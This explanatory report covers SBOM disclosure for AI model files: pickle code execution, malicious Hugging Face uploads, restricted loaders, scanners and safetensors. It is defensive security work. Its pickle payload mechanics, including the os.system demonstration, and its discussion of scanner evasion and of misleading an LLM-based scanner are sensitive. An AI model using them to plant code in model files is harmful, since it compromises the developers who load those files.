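# Supply-chain disclosure for AI model files: formats, provenance and loading code

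## What is a software bill of materials, and what does an AI model consist of?

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a program's components and how they depend on one another. Most commercial programs use open-source libraries, which in turn use others, and a buyer usually cannot see any of them. NIST's *Software Security in Supply Chains*, a guidance page from the US standards institute, compares the SBOM to the ingredient list on food packaging. AI models fit this scheme awkwardly because a supplier that builds a product around a model ships both ordinary code and very large files of weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Some of these files can run code when a program opens them. Governments have not settled whether a requirement to list components should cover weight files, or what a supplier would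 have to disclose about them.

### What the list contains and how firms use it

An SBOM lists a product's components as a tree, because each component may include others. Each entry gives at least a name, a version and a maker, and preferably an identifier used in databases, to distinguish the component from any other. One common identifier, the package URL, puts most of this information on one line, such as `pkg:maven/org.apache.logging.log4j/log4j-core@2.14.1`. Most SBOMs use one of two open formats, SPDX or CycloneDX, and the maintainers of both have begun adding ways to describe models and datasets.

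A software bill of materials normally doesn't list known vulnerabilities. It records a product's components at one point in time, but researchers keep finding new flaws in old components. *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, therefore recommended keeping vulnerability data in separate files and matching it to the component list.

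The Log4Shell flaw shows how the matching works. Log4j is a free Java library that records what a program is doing. In 2013 its volunteer maintainers accepted a feature that let a log message trigger a lookup on another server. Anyone who could get a string of their choice into a log, for example by typing it into a login form, could then make the machine fetch and run hostile code. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the first inquiry by a US government panel on major cyber incidents, reconstructs the events. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw on 24 November 2021, it became public on 9 December, and the Apache Software Foundation released a repaired version, 2.15.0, a day later. Within five days the network company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks per second.

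Suppose a firm runs 300 applications and holds an SBOM for each. On 10 December its security team searches the SBOMs for `log4j-core` at any version from 2.0-beta9, where the feature first appeared, up to 2.14.1, and finds it in 41 applications. Most of them use Log4j directly, but the payroll program includes it three levels down, inside a reporting tool that the payroll vendor bought from someone else. The team then asks which of the 41 an attacker could exploit, since a product may include a flawed library without running the flawed part. Vendors can answer with a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX), a companion notice that states whether a flaw affects a product. Apache published further repairs on 14, 18 and 28 December, and each time the team repeats the search with a new version number. The firm can rule out the flaw in the other 259 applications only if their SBOMs are complete.

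Few organisations could work like this in 2021. Nobody had a full list of the products that contained Log4j, and one federal cabinet department reported spending 33,000 hours on its response. The Cyber Safety Review Board spoke with groups representing organisations that already used SBOMs, and none reported having used them to find Log4j. The Board pointed to inconsistent field descriptions, missing version information and a lack of automation among SBOM recipients. The organisations that coped best knew where they used the library. The case is therefore good evidence for keeping an inventory but much weaker evidence for using SBOMs to do it, though NTIA had published its first minimum elements for SBOMs only five months earlier.

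### From the 2021 order to the 2026 minimum elements

Executive Order 14028, which President Biden issued on 12 May 2021, gave the Commerce Department 60 days to publish "minimum elements", the fields and practices that every SBOM should contain. NTIA, part of the department, had been working on SBOMs with industry since 2018 and published the elements on 12 July. The seven fields were supplier name, component name, version, other unique identifiers, dependency relationship, author of the SBOM data, and timestamp. NTIA recommended including a hash but did not require it. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and in practice it changes if any bit of the file changes.

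The work then passed to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the lead US agency for cybersecurity. CISA's *2025 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2025) was a draft with eleven fields, four of them new: hash, licence, the tool that generated the list, and the stage of development at which the list was generated. CISA took comments on it from 22 August to 3 October. Before the final version appeared, the White House budget director rescinded the 2022 federal purchasing policy on software security in a memorandum, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), calling the policy's accounting processes "unproven and burdensome". Agencies may still require an SBOM in their contracts, but they are not obliged to.

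CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) came out on 29 July 2026. Two other US agencies and fifteen agencies from thirteen other countries put their names to it. It replaces the 2021 text, and it creates no new legal requirement. There are now seventeen fields. Eight describe each component:

| Field | What the supplier enters | Change since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
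| Component name | The producer's own name for it | Allows several names |
| Component version | An identifier that marks this release, or "unknown" | Tightened |
| Component producer | The one organisation that created it, or "unknown provenance" | Replaces supplier name |
| Component identifiers | At least one database key, such as a package URL | Tightened |
| Component dependency relationship | Which components it needs in order to operate | Clarified |
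| Component hash value | A fingerprint of the executable file | New |
| Component hash algorithm | The method that produced the fingerprint | New |
| Component licence | The terms of use | New |

The other nine describe the SBOM itself: its author, the author's digital signature, its version and timestamp, the name and version of its data format, the name and version of the tool that made it, and the stage of development it reflects.

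The 2026 text covers AI only briefly. CISA and its partners state that the elements apply to all software, including AI software. They add that AI systems may have components that the elements do not cover, and mention the kind of information that developers publish in "model cards" and "data cards", which are short descriptions of a model or dataset. They decline to add any fields for AI and refer readers to separate guidance that the G7 countries issued in May 2026.

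Two details of the wording matter more for models than that paragraph does. An SBOM "may exclude non-code files", and the hash field covers an "executable component artifact". A supplier could reasonably read both as permission to leave out a weights file, or to list a model by name without a hash of its weights. CISA also narrowed the dependency field. Its 2025 draft covered a component "largely derived from" another, which would have suited a model that a company adapts from someone else's. The final 2026 definition covers only components that another component needs to run.

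This seems inconsistent with CISA's earlier position. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a policy memo from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) quote the agency as writing in 2023 that SBOMs should capture AI models and their dependencies, including data. They argue for an AI bill of materials, which extends an SBOM to models and datasets. Other writers call this an AIBOM, ML-BOM or "SBOM for AI". The practical reason for an extension, according to Courtenay Ngo of Microsoft, is that an SBOM generated in the ordinary way for an AI system may contain nothing about the system's weights or configuration.

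### A model as it lies on disk

Developers mostly get models from a model hub, a website for sharing and downloading them, of which Hugging Face is the best known. Each model has its own folder there, a repository. Take an invented one, `tern-7b`, a language model with seven billion weights that take up two bytes each:

```
pytorch_model.bin      14 GB    weights, in pickle format
model.safetensors      14 GB    the same weights, in safetensors format
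config.json             1 KB    configuration
tokenizer.json          9 MB    tokenizer
chat_template.jinja     3 KB    chat template
modeling_tern.py       40 KB    custom Python script
```

The two large files were created by serialisation, in which a program writes the objects in its memory to a file. Deserialisation reverses this by reading the file and rebuilding the objects. During training, the weights of `tern-7b` sit in memory as a few hundred arrays of numbers, each with a name and a shape. One of them might be a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, about 34 megabytes. Pickle, Python's built-in serialisation format, stores instructions for rebuilding objects, and those instructions can call functions as the file loads. A safetensors file holds only the arrays and a description of them.

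Neither file is a working model without code that specifies the order in which to multiply the arrays and what to do between multiplications. Developers usually combine the arrays and the code with a single call, `from_pretrained()`, in Hugging Face's Transformers library.

The call first fetches the files. Unless the developer specifies a revision, the library takes whatever is on the repository's main branch, so the same line of code can load different files later. To get the same files each time, the developer can give the identifier of a commit, which is a saved state of the repository.

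Next the library reads `config.json`, which holds the model's dimensions (how many layers, how wide) and names its architecture. The library passes these settings to a Python class that builds the model's structure, as Hugging Face's *Customizing models* describes. For a common architecture, that class ships with the library. `tern-7b` has an unusual design, so its makers wrote their own class and put it in `modeling_tern.py`, a practice described in Hugging Face's *Sharing custom models*. This script is an ordinary program, so it can do anything the user's account can do. The library does not run it unless a developer sets `trust_remote_code` to true, and Hugging Face advises developers to do so only for repositories they trust and whose code they have read.

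After setting up the model's structure, the library loads the weights. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, it uses the safetensors file if there is one. If `tern-7b` had only `pytorch_model.bin`, the library would load that file instead, which uses pickle, a format Hugging Face describes as "known to be unsecure". A safe copy protects only users whose software loads it. An older script that opens `pytorch_model.bin` by name still loads the same model from the riskier pickle file.

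The remaining two files handle text. The tokenizer splits text into pieces and gives each piece a number, because the model computes only with numbers. With the wrong tokenizer, the numbers stand for the wrong pieces and the output is nonsense. The chat template turns a conversation into one string, with markers that show where each speaker begins. It is a small program in a templating language, which the software runs after loading, each time it prepares a conversation for the model.

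The loading code is all the software that runs to turn these files into a working model. For `tern-7b`, it consists of the script in the repository, the Transformers library, the numerical library it runs on (PyTorch), the tokenizer software and Python. An ordinary SBOM handles most of this well because it was designed to list libraries with names and versions. The script is easier to miss because it may not be downloaded from the hub until the product first starts.

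Nothing in the folder proves where the files came from. If the makers of `tern-7b` publish the hash of `model.safetensors`, a user can compare it with the hash of the downloaded copy. The makers can also add a digital signature by combining the hash with a secret key, which lets anyone with the matching public key check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. Provenance is the wider record of who made a model, from what, by which process, and who has handled it since. The makers might have started from another company's model and trained it further on their own data. A volunteer might then have converted the pickle file to safetensors, and a distributor might have uploaded a copy under a new account. Lineage is the part of the record that identifies the earlier model.

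### What a disclosure rule might cover

A rule could require suppliers to disclose an AI model's file format, provenance and loading code. The 2026 minimum elements do not fully cover any of these.

The simplest is the file format, which none of the seventeen fields covers. The `tern-7b` repository holds both a pickle file and a safetensors file, so a supplier whose product contains the model would have to state which one the product loads.

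To disclose a model's provenance, the supplier would name its producer, give a hash of the weights, and identify the model the producer derived it from. If the supplier chooses to list the weights, the producer and hash fields provide part of this information, but there is no dedicated field for the original model.

The loading code would take the most work to describe. The supplier would have to list the libraries and their versions, list any script that comes with the model and its exact revision, and state whether the product has `trust_remote_code` switched on. This is a setting in the supplier's own software, and an inventory of components has no obvious place for it.

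## How can opening a pickle model file run an attacker's code?

When Python loads a pickle file, it carries out the instructions in the file, including any that an attacker has added. If someone has tampered with `pytorch_model.bin` in the invented `tern-7b` repository, the attacker's code runs while the weights are loading. The code has the same permissions as the program that opened the file, so on a developer's laptop it can usually read the developer's documents and stored passwords.

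### The pickle machine

Programmers call the part of Python that carries out these instructions the pickle machine. Comments in Python's source code describe it as mostly very simple. It has no loops, conditions or arithmetic, and it executes each instruction once, in order, until it reaches one named STOP. It keeps its objects in two places, the stack and the memo. The stack is a pile, and many instructions put an object on top or take objects off. The memo is a numbered store for objects that will be used again, such as an array that appears twice in a model. Whatever is left on the stack at STOP is the result of loading the file.

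Python's documentation lists the six instructions in a pickle file that holds the pair (1, 2). The first gives the version of the format. The next two put 1 and then 2 on the stack. The fourth replaces them with the pair, the fifth copies the pair to the memo, and the sixth is STOP. This file is harmless because its instructions only build and store values.

Pickle has dedicated instructions for numbers, text, lists and other simple types, but not for classes that programmers define themselves. Because such a class may need special treatment, it can have a method named `__reduce__`, which pickle calls when it saves an object of that class. The method returns a function and its arguments, and pickle writes both into the file. When someone loads the file, pickle calls the function with those arguments and uses the result as the rebuilt object. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025)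 gives the example of an array class whose `__reduce__` method returns a function for reading weights from disk, along with the name of the file to read.

According to Python's official *pickle* documentation, a pickle file stores the function's name and module but none of its code, so the computer that loads the file must already have the function. This hardly limits an attacker, because every Python installation includes functions that delete files, open network connections and run commands. Pickle does not check whether a function has anything to do with rebuilding an object, so a hostile `__reduce__` method can return `os.system`, which runs a line of text as an operating system command.

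Python's documentation includes a harmless demonstration, 35 bytes long, that does exactly this. *Security of Python's pickle and marshal modules*, a programmer's article, explains the letters that stand for its six instructions:

| In the file | Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| `c`, then `os` and `system` | GLOBAL | Imports the module `os` and fetches its function `system` | function |
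| `(` | MARK | Marks the place where the arguments begin | function, marker |
| `S'echo hello world'` | STRING | Adds the text | function, marker, text |
| `t` | TUPLE | Gathers everything above the marker into one bundle | function, bundle |
| `R` | REDUCE | Calls the function with the bundle as its arguments | 0 |
| `.` | STOP | Ends and returns the object on top | |

When Python reaches `R`, the operating system runs the command `echo hello world`, and the words appear on the screen. The command returns 0, which means it succeeded. That number goes onto the stack, so Python treats the file as if it had contained the number zero. The user sees no warning or error. An attacker would put a different command between the quotation marks. The same file could also rebuild a genuine set of weights, so that the model would work as the user expected.

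*SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) identifies six of pickle's 68 instructions that can lead to an attacker's code running. Ordinary model files use the same instructions for legitimate purposes, so finding one in a file is poor evidence of an attack. This complicates every defence described below.

### Why Python and PyTorch work this way

Python's maintainers do not regard this as a bug. Early versions of pickle included some checks on what a file could call. The maintainers removed them in Python 2.3, released in 2003, and abandoned "any pretense", in the words of a source code comment, that loading pickles from untrusted parties might be safe. Nobody had done enough security analysis to guarantee that it was, and the maintainers saw no use that would justify the work. In the current documentation, they tell readers to unpickle only data they trust and recommend simpler formats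 such as JSON for everything else. By default, JSON can represent only some of Python's built-in types and no custom classes, and loading an untrusted JSON file does not in itself let anyone run code. Pickle carries that risk because it can rebuild almost any object from any library, which requires calling that library's functions.

Using pickle is reasonable for a program that reads back its own files, which is how researchers mostly used PyTorch. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* explains that its save and load functions use pickle by default, so developers can store arrays inside ordinary Python objects. Someone who interrupts a training run can save the weights, the settings and the state of the training process with a single line of code. PyTorch packs the result into a ZIP archive that contains a pickle file named `data.pkl`. Developers can save the whole model as a Python object,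 but PyTorch recommends saving only its arrays.

With model hubs, researchers began to exchange pickle files with strangers. The security firm ReversingLabs points out that the rule of loading them only from trusted sources conflicts with the idea of an open platform where anyone can upload a model.

### Malicious files on Hugging Face

On 6 February 2025, ReversingLabs (2025) announced finding malicious code in two models on Hugging Face. Loading either model opened a reverse shell, meaning the victim's computer connected to a server whose address the attacker had written into the file and accepted commands from it. The firm's scanner had flagged the files because their pickle data could run code, start new processes and open network connections, and its researchers took the files apart and found the payload. Hugging Face's scanner, Picklescan, had not marked either model as unsafe. ReversingLabs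 reported the models to Hugging Face on 20 January. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed Picklescan to catch similar files.

CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’* reported that Karlo Zanki, who analysed the two models for ReversingLabs, thought they looked more like a proof of concept than part of an active attack. They did not imitate a popular model or use a name that people might type by mistake, two common ways to attract downloads.

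Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned*, a security firm's report last updated in July 2026, describes four PyTorch files that a suspicious account had uploaded to Hugging Face. Rapid7 found them while searching for malicious pickle files and analysed three. When loaded, two downloaded a script from the attacker's server and ran it without saving it to disk. The third contained a similar script, which fetched its final program from the same Hugging Face account. That program was a remote access trojan, which lets an attacker control a computer from elsewhere. The attacker had built it with VShell, a toolkit that its developer originally intended for authorised security tests. Hugging Face was already showing a warning about the files when Rapid7 examined them.

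Two of these files were 495 bytes long and the third was about 1.5 kilobytes. They were too small to hold a useful language model, and few people would have downloaded them expecting one. The attacker may have been testing the method, or may have used Hugging Face as a reputable site from which to fetch malware onto computers that were already compromised.

Neither company reports a victim. The cases show that attackers have put working malicious files on the largest model hub, but not how often anyone loads one. Other evidence suggests that the problem has grown. Kellas and colleagues cite researchers who found files that steal credentials, and an earlier study that found the rate of malicious uploads had risen fivefold within a year. Ohayon and colleagues cite an estimate that 95% of the malicious models seen on Hugging Face are pickle-based.

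### How common pickle still is

Many popular Hugging Face repositories still contain pickle files, despite the availability of safer formats. Kellas and colleagues examined every repository with at least 1,000 downloads a month at ten points between January 2023 and March 2025. The number of these repositories grew from 2,296 to 16,661 over that period. In March 2025, 44.9% of them contained at least one pickle file. Repositories with pickle files and no other format had more than 400 million downloads a month and included 29 of the 100 most downloaded repositories.

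Repositories that offered both pickle and safetensors had another 1.7 billion downloads. That figure is a poor measure of exposure, because it counts downloads of whole repositories and the Transformers library loads the safetensors copy by default. The 400 million downloads are a better measure of how much people depend on pickle, because they came from repositories that offer no other format.

Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, found a much lower percentage. They examined 10,023 repositories that users had created between July 2025 and June 2026 and that had more than 1,000 downloads a month, and 929 of them (9.3%) contained pickle files. The two percentages are not comparable, because the later one leaves out every repository created before July 2025, however popular it still is. The methods also differ slightly, as Kellas and colleagues identified formats by file extension, whereas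 Qin and colleagues checked the doubtful cases and excluded 580 of 10,125 suspected files. Most likely, the developers of popular new models have mostly moved away from pickle, while people continue to use many older models that rely on it.

Ohayon and colleagues reported in February 2026 that users had uploaded more than 1.3 million pickle files to Hugging Face over two quarters, compared with about 900,000 safetensors files. This count includes models that hardly anyone downloads, as well as files that hold no weights. For example, the Transformers library often saves the settings of a training run as `training_args.bin`, which is a pickle file. The developers of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 released their weights as safetensors, but Kellas and colleagues found adapted versions of all three that included a pickle file of training settings.

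A supplier could truthfully state that its weights are in safetensors and still ship a pickle file in the same folder. A rule about disclosing file formats would therefore have to cover every file the product might load, including those that hold no weights.

### Restricted loaders

One way to make pickle safer is to limit the functions that a file can fetch. A restricted loader has a list of approved functions, called an allowlist, and stops with an error when a file refers to anything else. Python's documentation shows how to build such a loader by replacing `find_class`, the method that the pickle machine uses to look up functions and classes, with a stricter version. The documentation's example permits only five harmless types, including `range` and `set`. This loader stops with an error when the "hello world" file refers to `os.system`, so the command never runs.

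PyTorch has included a restricted loader, which developers turn on with `weights_only=True`, since version 1.13 in 2022. It permits the functions needed to rebuild plain arrays and some simple types, and according to PyTorch's documentation it cannot import anything else while loading a file. Developers had to turn it on themselves for more than two years, until PyTorch made it the default in version 2.6, which the newsletter *Weekly Project News* dates to 29 January 2025. PyTorch's notice of the change, *BC-Breaking Change*, calls the old default "inherently unsafe" and refers to a case in which an intern at ByteDance attacked large computing clusters. PyTorch's release announcement warned that the new default would break compatibility with some existing code, but described it as an important security improvement.

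Kellas and colleagues estimated how many model repositories PyTorch's restricted loader would break. They took the 1,500 most popular of the 4,553 repositories that offered only pickle, and for 1,426 of them they could list the functions that the files import without running the files. In 219 of those 1,426 repositories (15.4%), at least one file imported something that the loader blocks. Users had downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in the last month of the study. Only 36 functions and classes accounted for all the blocked imports, and many came from well-known libraries such as NumPy and Transformers. A user can add functions to the allowlist, but has to work out alone which ones are safe.

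Some library makers turn off PyTorch's restricted loader after users complain that their models no longer load. Flair, a library for processing text, does so because its own models need functions that are not on PyTorch's list of permitted functions. One of these models, which recognises names in English text, has more than a million downloads. Someone who loads it through Flair gets no protection from the restricted loader, even with an up-to-date copy of PyTorch, and may not know it. An ordinary software bill of materials would list PyTorch 2.6 and Flair, but would not show that Flair had disabled PyTorch's main defence against hostile model files.

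Restricted loaders can also have bugs. OSV's *PyTorch* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes CVE-2025-32434, which let a malicious file run code even with `weights_only=True`. The flaw affected version 2.5.1 and earlier. Version 2.6.0 fixed it, and the entry appeared eleven weeks after that release, on 18 April 2025. In the advisory, which OSV reproduces, the person who reported the flaw pointed out that PyTorch's documentation had described this setting as safe, so users who followed that advice were exposed.

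A second flaw, discovered later, let a malicious file corrupt the computer's memory while the restricted loader was reading it, which might allow the file to run code. PyTorch fixed this in version 2.10.0, according to *CVE-2026-24747*, an entry in the security tracker of the Linux distribution Debian. The tracker lists the PyTorch packages in two Debian releases as vulnerable: bookworm and trixie, which has version 2.6.0.

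Both flaws are ordinary bugs in an ordinary library, so a firm can use its existing software bills of materials (SBOMs) to find them. If the SBOMs are accurate, the firm can search them for old versions of PyTorch as it would for Log4j, without knowing anything about the model.

### PickleBall, an allowlist for each library

PyTorch's allowlist is the same for every model, so it blocks harmless files from libraries such as Flair. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, a tool that creates a separate allowlist for each library. It uses the library's source code to infer which functions its models need, since people who train models rarely publish the code they used to save them.

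PickleBall starts from the class that represents the model, for example Flair's class for labelling text. If the class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall approves the function the method returns and then examines the types of that function's arguments. Otherwise it approves the class itself and then examines its subclasses and the types of everything an object of that class contains. It repeats this for each new type until none are left. This produces a list of what a file may fetch and a much shorter list of what it may call. Generating both lists took between 9 and 30 seconds for each library.

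A modified pickle machine then enforces the lists. If a file refers to something not on them, PickleBall substitutes a dummy object and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. This keeps many harmless models working, including some Flair models whose files contain training leftovers that aren't needed to run them. Enforcement added about 2% to loading times.

To test PickleBall, Kellas and colleagues collected 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious files. Other researchers had identified 82 of the malicious files on Hugging Face, and Kellas and colleagues made the other two. A benign model counted as a success if it loaded and gave the same output as with unrestricted pickle. PickleBall loaded 201 of the 252 benign models (79.8%) and blocked all 84 malicious files. PyTorch's restricted loader also blocked all 84 but loaded only 157 of the benign models (62.3%).

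Of the 51 models PickleBall could not load, 44 came from two image-recognition libraries, YOLOv5 and YOLOv11, and failed because their files refer to the same functions by inconsistent names. Better engineering might fix this. The 79.8% load rate also understates how PickleBall would perform on pickle models in general, since the test concentrated on libraries that add their own classes, which are harder to handle. However, Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before their analysis would work.

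The perfect score on malicious files may overstate how well PickleBall would stop an attacker who knew its allowlists. Nearly all of these files came from attackers who had no reason to think about PickleBall, and the files relied on functions such as `eval` and `system` that no sensible allowlist would contain. Someone who knew the lists might look for a harmful combination of approved functions. They would have some room to do so, because files from most of the 16 libraries called only two functions, while PickleBall's lists allowed about 61. Kellas and colleagues know of no attack of this kind but do not rule it out. Qin and colleagues also later inspected one of the 84 files labelled malicious, ran it in an isolated environment, and concluded that it was benign.

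PickleBall does not address tampering with the weights, so a file could pass every check described here and still contain a model trained to misbehave.

### Scanners

A model scanner inspects a file without loading it and reports anything suspicious. Most scanners use a denylist of functions known to be dangerous, whereas a restricted loader uses an allowlist. The advantage of scanners is that they don't change how files load, so nothing stops working. Hugging Face runs several scanners on every upload, including Picklescan and ModelScan, and lets users decide what to do about the results.

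Kellas and colleagues ran two scanners and the two loaders on the same files. Unlike most scanners, ModelTracer loads each file and monitors what the file does. Qin and colleagues left ModelTracer out of their tests because loading the files is unsafe on an ordinary computer.

| Tool | Type | Malicious files missed, of 84 | Benign files flagged or refused, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scanner | 9 | 16 |
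| ModelTracer | Scanner | 40 | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Loader | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Loader | 0 | 51 |

Both scanners missed malicious files, as Picklescan did in the ReversingLabs case. A denylist can contain only what its makers have thought of, so a clean result does not prove that a file is safe. Conventional antivirus software does worse. ClamAV, a widely used antivirus program, detected three of the 79 malicious model files on which Ohayon and colleagues tested it.

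Scanners also raise false alarms, because harmless and hostile files often use the same functions. Python's `getattr`, which looks up a part of an object by name, is useful to attackers, but YOLO models also need it to rebuild themselves. Qin and colleagues studied 8,859 pickle files from popular new repositories, of which Hugging Face had labelled 5,840 as safe, 2,998 as needing caution and 21 as unsafe. They examined the 21 by hand and found that all were benign. Most were adapted YOLO models that used `getattr` in the normal way. They also found nothing malicious in 685 pickle files for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result. Among popular models, then, nearly every alarm is likely to be false, and users have good reason to start ignoring them.

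Two research groups tried in 2026 to build scanners that make fewer mistakes of both kinds. SafePickle, by Ohayon and colleagues, counts how often each pickle instruction occurs in a file and converts the counts to percentages. A machine-learning classifier then decides whether the pattern resembles that of malicious or benign files, without using a list of functions. The team trained and tested it on 727 Hugging Face files, 648 benign and 79 malicious, which it had labelled by converting each into readable Python code.

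Ohayon and colleagues report an F1 score of 90.01% for the best SafePickle classifier, against 62.75% for the best existing scanner. F1 combines the share of malicious files that a tool finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and it is high only if both are. SafePickle does better on this collection, but by less than these scores suggest. The published detection rates correspond to 14 of 16 malicious test files found and 4 of 130 benign ones wrongly flagged, which gives an F1 of 82%. Averaging that with the equivalent score for recognising benign files gives the reported 90.01%, whereas the scores for Picklescan and ClamAV cover malicious files only.

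The classifier did not keep that lead on files from elsewhere. When Ohayon and colleagues trained it on their own collection and tested it on PickleBall's, it found 93% of the malicious files but wrongly flagged about 39% of the benign ones. They report an F1 of 81.22% for it, compared with 86.79% for Picklescan and 76.09% for PickleBall. The 81.22% is hard to reconcile with the detection rates, which would give an F1 of about 59% on the full collection. They also report that ModelScan flagged every benign file in this collection, while Kellas and colleagues found that it flagged 16 of 252, so the two teams probably interpreted its output differently.

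DITTO, by Qin and colleagues, is based on the idea that what a file does with a function matters more than the function's name. It works through the file's instructions as the pickle machine would, but records each import and call instead of executing it. It then discards the routine steps and gives the rest to a large language model, which judges whether the file is only rebuilding a model. For a YOLO file, the record shows `getattr` looking up a standard part of the network. For a malicious file from Hugging Face, it shows the attacker's text being passed to `eval`, which runs text as Python code.

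Qin and colleagues tested DITTO on 959 benign and 92 malicious files, including almost all of PickleBall's. It found all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged an average of seven benign ones, or 0.7%. Picklescan also caught every malicious file it could scan, but it flagged 28.7% of the benign ones. ModelScan flagged only 4.9% of the benign files, but it missed 8.4% of the malicious files it scanned and produced no result for a fifth of the collection. If the 9,544 pickle files that Qin and colleagues found in popular new repositories are all benign, Picklescan would wrongly flag about 2,700 of them at these rates and DITTO about 70, few enough for a small team to check by hand.

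DITTO's accuracy depends heavily on the language model inside it. The main results come from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that printed a message without doing damage. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. DITTO takes about four seconds per file, while the older scanners take a fraction of a second, and Qin and colleagues accept that a sophisticated attacker might still mislead the language model. They also built the test collection themselves, partly from files they already knew the older scanners got wrong, so an independent test may well find a smaller difference in accuracy between DITTO and those scanners.

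## Do other file formats and loading steps carry the same risk?

Other common formats carry much less risk than pickle. Kellas and colleagues attribute the difference to what each format can express. A pickle file can contain a call to almost any Python function, whereas a safetensors file can hold little more than arrays of numbers, and most other formats lie between the two. But a program that loads a model also reads configuration files, templates and sometimes scripts. Since 2025, researchers have found several ways to run code through those files even when the weights are in a safe format.

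### Inside a safetensors file

docs.rs' *Crate safetensors*, the library's documentation, divides a safetensors file into three parts. The first 8 bytes hold the length of the header. The header comes next, as text in JSON format, and describes each array. The rest of the file is the arrays themselves, one after another. The source code of the official reader, docs.rs' *safetensors/tensor.rs*, includes a complete sample file of 84 bytes:

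| Bytes | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | `3C 00 00 00 00 00 00 00` | The header is 60 bytes long |
| 9–68 | `{"test":{"dtype":"I32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}` | There is one array, named `test` |
| 69–84 | Sixteen zero bytes | The array's four numbers are all 0 |

`3C` is hexadecimal for 60. The format stores the least significant byte first, so the zeros after it don't change the value. `I32` means 32-bit (4-byte) integers, so a two-by-two array of them takes up 16 bytes. The offsets 0 and 16 mark where the array begins and ends, counting from the start of the data.

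The reader takes the header's length from the first 8 bytes and stops if it is more than 100 million or runs past the end of the file. It then reads the header and checks the arrays in order. The first array must begin at position 0, and each later one where the previous one ended. The space each array takes up must match its shape and number type. The last array must end where the file ends, which here is after 84 bytes (8 for the length, 60 for the header and 16 for the data). The reader would reject the file if somebody added one byte to the end or changed the shape to two by three, which would need 24 bytes of data.

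The reader never looks up a function named in the file. The number type has to come from a fixed list, the shape and offsets are whole numbers, and the array's name is only a label. Someone who controls all 84 bytes can choose the numbers in the model, which may itself do harm, but cannot make a correct reader do anything except load them.

The header may also contain a section named `__metadata__`, which holds short pieces of text. The reader passes this text to the program without interpreting it. The format does not restrict how the program then uses the text, and in one case below that use led to a serious flaw.

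### The 2023 audit and the new maintainer

The security company Trail of Bits examined the safetensors library in March 2023 for Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI. Its report, *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023), lists ten findings from two person-weeks of work, with three rated medium severity and none rated high. In the clients' summary, *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, EleutherAI states that the auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run code.

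The problem the auditors emphasized most was that the reader ignored any extra data after the last array. This let them build polyglots, files that are valid in two formats at once, by combining safetensors with PDF, ZIP or Keras. A company might inspect such a file as a harmless safetensors model while a different program opened it as a Keras model with a backdoor. Hugging Face then added a check for extra data, which makes the reader refuse an 85-byte version of the sample above.

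Another finding concerned overflow in size calculations. A size stored in 64 bits wraps around to zero at 2^64, so an array of 2^32 by 2^32 one-byte numbers would appear to need no space. The current reader stops with an error when a multiplication overflows.

The auditors also looked at the script that converts PyTorch files to safetensors. It has to open the original file with pickle, so the conversion itself can run an attacker's code. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt. *Free Hugs*, an article by the security company Checkmarx, objects that a command-line option skips the prompt, and that people often copy commands from a model's README without reading them closely. The resulting safetensors file is safe to open, but whoever converted it was exposed to the risk. A careful user converts unfamiliar files on an isolated machine or doesn't convert them at all.

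By 26 April 2023 Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten findings. It withdrew its fix for the tenth, which concerned empty arrays, because PyTorch itself produces them. Hugging Face has not followed the auditors' broader advice to replace the JSON header and to begin each file with a signature and a version number. JSON parsers differ, for example in how they treat a name that appears twice, so two programs could load different models from the same file. A small discrepancy of this kind remains because the format's rules require the header to begin with an opening brace, but the official reader has that check switched off in its source code.

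One short audit of a 2023 version cannot establish that today's library has no flaws, but the security company Snyk lists no known vulnerabilities in the latest version of the Python package. The format is also small enough for a programmer to read all its checks in an afternoon, which is not true of pickle or most of the formats below.

Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) announced on 8 April that the safetensors trademark, code repository and governance had moved from Hugging Face to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. The format is unchanged, and two Hugging Face employees still lead the work day to day. They are working with the PyTorch team so that PyTorch itself may use safetensors to save models. If that happens, developers could avoid pickle without choosing to, which would probably reduce the number of new pickle files more than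 any warning has.

### GGUF and memory errors in file readers

GGUF dates from August 2023. Its designers built it for loading and running language models quickly, and it is common among people who run models on their own computers. A GGUF file holds the model's weights, settings, tokenizer and usually its chat template, so one file can replace most of the `tern-7b` folder. The file contains no code for the model's architecture. Programs such as llama.cpp, which made the format popular, have that code built in.

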